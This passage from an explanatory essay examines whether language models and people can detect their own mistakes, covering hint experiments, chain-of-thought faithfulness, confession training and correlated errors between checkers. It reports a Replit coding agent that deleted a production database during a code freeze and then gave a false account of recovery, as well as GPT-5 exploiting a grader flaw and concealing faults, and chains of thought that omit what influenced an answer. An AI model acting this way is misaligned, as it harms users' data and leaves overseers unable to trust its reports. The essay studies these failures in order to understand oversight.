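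Luck of this kind matters less in Young's experiment, because the model had to switch to one particular wrong answer. The sixth kind of hint, which contained no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, gives a rough idea of how often this might happen by chance. The models switched to that answer 186 times. If 186 of the 650 switches after the "earlier conversation" hint were also accidental, and none of those counted as acknowledged, the models acknowledged the hint in about 50% of the remaining cases, not 35.5%. The same correction raises the figure for the professor's opinion only from 53.9% to 59.3%. So chance probably explains some of the missing acknowledgments, but far from all of them.

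A chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can still be faithful. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to consider option B first and find an argument for it. That argument might then produce the answer, even though the model would never have looked for it without the professor's opinion. This is a reasonable defense of the chain of thought as a description of the reasoning, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what misled the model, because the chain of thought doesn't mention the professor's opinion.

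The best-supported objection is that models can use a simple hint without writing about it. A model can pick up an answer stated in the prompt while processing the text, but it has to write down at least some of the steps when a hint takes several to work out. METR therefore predicted that chains of thought would be more revealing when the hint was harder.

To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers used difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model had failed on all ten attempts. They wrote 131 clues to the answers. Some stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a line of Latin and adding 4,002. They also estimated how often each model could solve a clue without writing anything down. Then they gave the clues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B.

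METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't solve without a chain of thought. It found only three in which a model seemed neither to show the steps nor to mention the clue, and in those the model may have solved the problem itself. When the clues simply stated the answer, the models' explanations were often unfaithful.

This strongly supports the prediction, but the standard was relaxed. A chain of thought passed if it showed every major step, even if it was wrong about where those steps came from. METR gives an invented example in which the clue reads "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7, and answers 23. This counts as faithful because a reader can follow the calculation, although the dream is made up. By the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even when the clues were complex.

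So a chain of thought can record a calculation accurately without properly explaining where it came from. METR showed how useful the record can be by having another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue. This second model recognized 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly suspected only 3.8% of the runs in which a model had solved the problem honestly. It recognized about 99% of the runs with the simplest clues, although the models that used those clues often failed to mention them.

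The reader's task may have been easier than in practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt that strongly encouraged the models to use them. The honest runs came from easier problems with different prompts, and these differences could have helped the reader detect when a model had used a clue.

Mistakes that need written steps are easier to find in a model's chain of thought than influences that don't. If a model miscalculates in the middle of a long solution, the wrong step will often be written down. METR warns that simpler behavior, such as agreeing with the user or taking a job applicant's protected characteristics into account, may leave no trace in the chain of thought. These are biases, the kind of error that people also find hardest to detect in themselves.

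Even a long chain of thought may not be what produced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that used probes to show that a model's answer is sometimes fixed early, even though the model goes on to write reasoning as if the answer were still open. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting their reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, the reasoning probably did little to determine that answer. The effect of these changes on the answers varied widely by task.

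Models may also acknowledge some influences more often than others. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, the low acknowledgment rates partly reflect cases in which the hint was helpful. But Young's hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models still failed to acknowledge almost a third of them.

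### Describing one's own preferences

In the hint experiments, nobody asked the models what had influenced them, so a model that didn't mention a hint might still have been able to report its influence. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested what models can report when asked, using the same approach as the studies of how people weigh up homes.

Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor choosing between refrigerators. Each choice involved five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each one. The character chose the option with the higher weighted total.

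Suppose Macbeth weights floor area at −40 and ceiling height at +80. On a scale from 0 to 1, one condo scores 0.9 for area and 0.3 for ceiling height, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6. If they are otherwise identical, the first is worth −36 + 24 = −12 and the second −16 + 48 = 32, so Macbeth chooses the second. The models were given 50 such choices for each character, but never the weights.

After this training, the researchers gave each model new pairs of options and estimated the weights it used to choose between them. In separate conversations, they asked it to imagine making a choice and to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't guessing from common sense. They also couldn't have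 inferred their preferences from their own choices, because no choices appeared in the conversation.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights. This is well below the 0.80 that people reached in one of Morris and colleagues' studies. (Further training made the models' reports more accurate.)

It isn't clear that the models were observing anything. Plunkett and colleagues say that they didn't test for introspection, and that training the models on choices may also have disposed them to describe the weights correctly. A model might learn that Macbeth likes high ceilings much as it learns that he is Scottish. It could then use this fact both to choose for him and to answer questions about him, without monitoring its choices as it makes them. The named characters make this reading more plausible, because the reports could reflect knowledge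 about Macbeth as much as knowledge about the model.

A stored fact of this kind could still help explain a recurring mistake. In an earlier study that Plunkett and colleagues build on, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. A user who knew this could be wary of the models' financial advice. But a stored fact describes how a model usually chooses, not what happened on one occasion. If a misleading remark in the prompt pushed the model toward a condo with low ceilings, the model would presumably still report that it cares most about high ceilings.

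Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by changing how a model weighs an attribute without training it, for example by altering its activations while it chooses. If its reports followed the change, the information would have to come from the choice itself, whereas if they stayed the same, the model would probably be repeating what it had learned. The experiments with injected concepts show that models can sometimes report an altered state, but those reports were crude, and reporting how heavily they weigh an attribute would require much more detail.

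### Asking a model why it went wrong

When a model makes a mistake, many users ask it why. To answer, the model can use the text of the conversation and perhaps its earlier activations, as Claude seems to have done when it disowned a word it hadn't chosen. It can also make up a plausible story from what it has learned about mistakes in general. Users can't tell from the reply which of these it did.

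AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a new conversation in which the writer brought up earlier advice to hire a giraffe. ChatGPT had never given that advice, but it apologized and explained itself. This is an anecdote, and other models may object to the false premise. But it has the same structure as the choice-blindness experiments, in which people gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A model's apologies are poor evidence about its actual mistakes if it also apologizes when it hasn't made any.

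In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live company database while Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to make no changes. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent said when pushed that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment" and had "panicked".

According to Lemkin's posts, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent also told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

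| What the agent reported | What is known |
|---|---|
| It deleted production data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this |
| It had destroyed all versions, so a rollback was impossible | False, because Lemkin recovered the data |
| It panicked | Nobody has published evidence of its internal state |

Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have fabricated its answer about the rollback or not known what recovery options it had. The public evidence can't settle this. According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback feature covers database changes, but that description refers to the development environment, and the lost data was in production. The agent may therefore have drawn a reasonable conclusion from incomplete information and stated it as fact. Its claim to have destroyed every version is harder to excuse, because it was describing its own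 actions.

Lemkin may also have influenced the confession. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin berated the agent and asked it to write an apology letter to Replit's support staff. A model told to apologize is likely to do so, and "I panicked" is the kind of thing people write in apologies. An accurate list of the commands it had run would have been less dramatic, and Lemkin could have checked it against the system's records.

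Masad's response addressed a different kind of cause. Fortune reports that Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan without touching live code. These changes are consistent with the agent's admission that it had run database commands without permission, but the engineers could not have fixed anything based on its statement that it had panicked.

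## Can self-monitoring be trained, and what does an outside check add?

Practice with feedback improves many skills and might also make people better judges of their own answers. Better confidence ratings are not enough to show this, because ratings can improve without helping someone find any mistakes. For example, a bookkeeper who learns that she is overconfident can lower every rating by ten points and still not know which total to recheck. Similarly, a language model can be trained to report one kind of planted disturbance more accurately without getting better at detecting its own mistakes.

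### Rewarding people for accurate confidence

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, trained 61 people online over several weeks. On each trial, participants said which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The program kept adjusting the brightness so everyone got about 75% right. Over eight training sessions of 270 trials each, 32 people earned points for coping with harder images, and 29 earned points for confidence ratings that matched their accuracy. The program converted each rating into a probability, *p*, and subtracted the Brier score from 1, so higher scores were better. The table shows the average score of someone who gets 75% right and always gives the same rating.

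| Rating | *p* | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 |

Someone with no discrimination at all can therefore raise her score from 0.64 to 0.81 by changing all her 2s to 3s.

After the training, everyone took a final test without feedback. The people who had earned points for accurate confidence were better calibrated, even on a memory task they had not practiced. Their ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ had also risen, which suggests better discrimination, but this effect was much smaller. The published statistics imply that the type of feedback accounted for about 11% of the differences between people in how much the ratio changed, compared with 39% for calibration and 46% for average confidence. The data were inconclusive about whether the ratio had improved on the memory task.

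Carpenter and colleagues argue that the improvement in discrimination was real, because in their simulations a general rise in confidence improved calibration but lowered the ratio. They tested people only once after the training, so the experiment cannot show how long any benefit lasted.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalyzed the data and found that most of the gain came too early for training to explain it. The ratio rose between the initial test and the first training session, when participants also began to earn rewards and the meaning of the confidence scale changed. After that, the two groups did not change in significantly different ways. In the initial test, a rating of 1 meant "very low confidence", which most people would take to mean a guess with a 50% chance of being right. Under the reward formula, it meant that the answer was certainly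 wrong. People rarely feel sure that they have just misjudged the brightness of an image, so participants had good reason to stop using the low ratings.

Rouy and colleagues then ran the training again with 18 new people, offering rewards from the start and treating a rating of 1 as a 50% chance throughout. This time the ratio did not improve compared with that of the original control group. The data were about six times as likely if the training had no effect as if it had one. This is moderate evidence from a small sample. The researchers had planned for up to 100 participants in case the effect was small, but they stopped at 18 because the evidence had passed a threshold set in advance. A modest benefit remains possible but can't be counted on.

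Haddara and Rahnev (2022) tested simpler feedback in a much larger study, *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*. They asked 443 people to judge whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os and to rate their confidence. About half were told after each trial whether they had been right. Feedback did not improve people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Meta-*d*′, which measures this ability, averaged 1.23 with feedback and 1.33 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 60 people did 500 trials a day for seven days, and feedback still made no difference to meta-*d*′.

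Feedback improved one aspect of calibration. Among people who received it, those who performed better were also more confident on average (a correlation of 0.27), while the correlation without feedback was almost zero. The improvement disappeared when everyone switched to a nearly identical task with red and blue circles and no feedback.

In Carpenter and colleagues' experiment, better calibration carried over to a memory task, possibly because people had learned how to use the rating scale, which was the same in both tasks. In Haddara and Rahnev's, it did not carry over from letters to circles, possibly because people had learned how well they were doing at one task, which is a poor guide to how well they would do at another. Better discrimination could in principle transfer too, because *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* reports that how efficiently people judge their own answers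 depends partly on resources shared across tasks. But the evidence that feedback improves discrimination in the first place is weak.

### Considering the opposite

Biased judgments call for a different kind of help, because people who search their thoughts for a bias usually find nothing. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston compared two instructions for supporters and opponents of the death penalty, who read one study suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. People normally judge the study that agrees with them to be better and become more convinced of what they already believed.

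Telling some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible did little to reduce their bias. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias. In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair.

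Someone told to be unbiased has to monitor herself, because she must notice a bias before she can correct it. Someone who considers the opposite doesn't have to notice anything. Imagining the other result gives her new evidence, which can change her judgment even if she never learns that it was biased. Mata describes a similar effect with trick questions, where people became less sure of a tempting wrong answer once they had thought of other answers. The method is limited, though, because someone who has learned to spell "separate" with three *e*s can consider another spelling and find no reason to prefer it.

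Giving people an instruction just before a task shows only whether they can follow it. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested whether one training session could have a lasting effect. Participants either watched an instructional video or played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. One experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot, and the tendency to explain behavior by character rather than circumstances. A second covered three other biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. The table shows the smallest average reduction in bias relative to participants' own scores before training.

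| Training | Immediately afterward | At least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 32% | 24% |
| Video | 19% | 19% |

These effects are substantial for a single session, and they extended to types of problem that the training had not included. Participants may still have recognized the later questions as tests of bias. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge gave 290 graduate students a business case without the students knowing that it measured confirmation bias. Those who had already been trained were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. The researchers relied on differences in the course schedule instead of assigning students at random, so this evidence is a little weaker than a true experiment.

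Most of these tests measured whether people made biased judgments, not whether they could tell which of their judgments were biased. The training on the bias blind spot comes closest, because it made people less likely to call themselves less biased than others. But that could be another general shift, like lowering every confidence rating by ten points. A person can accept that she is as prone to bias as anyone else and still not know whether bias affected her opinion of the candidate she interviewed this morning.

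### Training models to report on themselves

Researchers can train a language model to report its internal states because they can create those states and so know the right answer. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained a model this way to find which of ten sentences contained an injected concept. They varied the injection layer so that the model could not succeed by monitoring only one layer.

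The table shows how often three Llama models found the right sentence, averaged over many layers and injection strengths. Chance is 10%.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The smallest model clearly learned something. Hahami and colleagues also report that its new ability transferred to a task it had not practiced, saying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, but the transfer was only partial. Its average score on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Each pair of sentences appeared twice with the strengths swapped, so a model that always named the same sentence would score 50%. Training therefore raised its average from below chance to about chance. With the most favorable layer and strengths, it was right every time, which it had never been before, but its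 average across the other conditions can't have been better than about chance.

Such training may not help with ordinary mistakes. After training with random noise instead of concepts, the 1B model found only 14.9% of injected concepts. A model that learns to notice one kind of artificial disturbance may therefore miss another, and an ordinary mistake is probably more different still. Every training example also contained an injection, and the model's reply already began by saying that it had detected one, so the model never practiced deciding whether there was a disturbance. Hahami and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the ability extends to natural problems such as faulty reasoning.

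### Training models to say what changed their answer

In the hint experiments, models often did not mention a hint that had led them to a wrong answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to report this kind of influence. They gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions with a short hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples to serve as an outside observer.

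| Model making the prediction | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The researchers chose the questions so that the hint changed about half the answers, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Training largely corrected this, and the model's lead of 25 percentage points over Llama suggests it had information about itself that Llama lacked.

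As with self-prediction, though, the trained copy may simply have worked out internally how it would answer without the hint. The result would still help someone who wants to know what misled the model, but they must already suspect the hint, because the question names it. The method also covers only answers given immediately, without a chain of thought.

Another of their experiments suggests that a close relative of a model can describe its internal features about as well as the model itself can. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe which kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76.2, those of the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and those of Qwen3 8B scored 70.3. The researchers think the Llama models did better because their activations are more similar to those being described.

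Models sometimes learn to report their preferences accurately without being trained on reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen models to choose on behalf of characters with random preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. After 1,000 training steps, the 32B model chose well, but its descriptions of its preferences correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.83, although its choices had improved only slightly. None of the smaller Qwen models showed this late improvement in reporting when all their layers were trained.

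The preferences seemed to move to earlier layers during training, perhaps where the parts of the network that produce descriptions could use them. Training only the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers in a 14B model made its reports much more accurate than training all 40.

Atkinson and colleagues also measured how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in models whose reports were accurate (average similarity 0.34, compared with 0.08). This is evidence that an accurate report and the choice it describes have a common cause. But that cause could be a stored fact about the character, which would not help a model detect a slip it had just made.

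Tang and colleagues (2026) use interventions during training to make a model's reports depend on the states they describe. As in concept injection, this keeps the model from succeeding by using clues in the text. The approach requires a state that researchers know how to change, and nobody has found one common to all ordinary mistakes.

Training models on examples of self-correction or on stated confidence deals with ordinary wrong answers more directly, and both methods have improved how some models handle them. In a review cited by Liu and colleagues, Mark Steyvers and Megan Peters suggest that people and models may differ in how much training improves their self-monitoring and how widely the improvement carries over. The experiments on brightness and letters suggest that people don't set a high standard for models to meet.

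### What a confession can cover

A model may also know about a fault and not mention it. In December 2025, OpenAI published a method for training models to admit such faults. After answering, the model is asked for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it was meant to follow, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, so the model should have nothing to gain by hiding what it did.

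OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and gave it tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, such as exploiting a flaw in an automatic grader. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including the many where it followed its instructions, so it failed to confess to a larger share of its faults. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its faults. OpenAI found that training improved confessions only modestly, so the model must already have been admitting to many faults when asked.

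Confession training rewards a model for reporting errors it can already detect, so it doesn't cover errors the model doesn't know it has made. If the diner had to confess after adding up the bill, she would honestly but mistakenly say that she had added the figures correctly. OpenAI's researchers likewise attributed many missed confessions to confusion rather than deceit. A model can mention in its confession that it was unsure, which may help with guesses, but if it makes a confident error based on a false belief, its confession will report no error.

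### What a second checker adds

An outside check avoids many of these problems, because the checker does not need access to anyone's mind. Suppose a checker misses 30% of errors. If a second checker misses the same share and their misses are independent, both will miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. If they always miss the same errors, the second adds nothing and 30% remain. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation *r* between their misses, where *m* is the share that each one misses:

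errors missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses | Errors missed by both | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

A second checker's independence can matter more than their skill. If the first checker misses 30% of errors, a second who misses half of all errors, independently of the first, leaves 15% undetected. A more careful second checker who misses only 30%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, leaves 19.5%. Adding a checker also increases false alarms. If two independent checkers each wrongly flag 10% of right answers, together they will flag 19%.

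Checkers who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the easy errors and 50% of the hard ones, and half of all errors are hard. Each misses 30% overall, but both miss the same 13% of errors, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this problem in software in 1986. They had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran a million tests on each. Several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

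Two answers from the same person are even less independent. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to estimate quantities, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error, but an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from someone else. After three weeks, it helped about a third as much, perhaps because people had partly forgotten their first guess. The diner would probably do better to recheck the bill after dessert than right away, and better still to have her friend check it.

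### What other people know better

An outside observer also has blind spots. In 2010, Simine Vazire tested which personality traits people judge best in themselves and which traits others judge best. Her 165 participants rated their own personalities, and up to four friends and four strangers rated each participant. She compared these ratings with the participants' results on a series of behavioral tests.

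| Traits related to | Best judges |
|---|---|
| Anxiety and emotional stability | The person herself |
| Intelligence and creativity | Friends |
| Outgoingness | All about equally good |

Vazire had predicted this pattern. Anxiety is hard to see from the outside, so the person who feels it has an advantage in judging it. Intelligence matters a lot to people's self-image, so they have trouble judging their own, and their friends have less reason to flatter them. Outgoing behavior is easy to see and matters less to self-image, so nobody has much of an advantage.

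The study was about lasting traits, not single mistakes, but it suggests which questions are better answered by the person and which by an outsider. The diner knows better whether she felt distracted while adding, but her friend can probably judge better whether she is as good at arithmetic as she thinks. In Morris and colleagues' study of homes, too, people knew better than observers what mattered to them. An outsider can also help someone use her own knowledge, as the interviewers did when they helped students detect swapped photographs.

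### When models check models

Developers often use one language model to check another, which is cheap and fast. But models learn from much the same texts, so they may make the same errors. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer made especially similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

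The 60% figure may be slightly too high because answer keys are sometimes wrong, and two models that both give the correct answer then appear to share an error. The figure also doesn't measure how often a second model misses the first one's errors, because a model checking an answer may reject one it would have given itself. Gemma rejected about a third of its own wrong trivia answers. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat agreement between two strong models as independent confirmation.

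Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve. When models acted as judges, they gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for ability. A developer who picks the strongest available model as a checker may therefore get one that shares many of the errors it is supposed to catch.

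A checker that works differently is more likely to be independent. A program that runs a model's code can catch a bug that every model overlooks, if the tests cover it. A calculator would have caught the diner's mistake, because it would have carried the 2 correctly. But if she had instead misread the 27 as a 17 and typed that in, the calculator would have shown 71 and confirmed her wrong answer.
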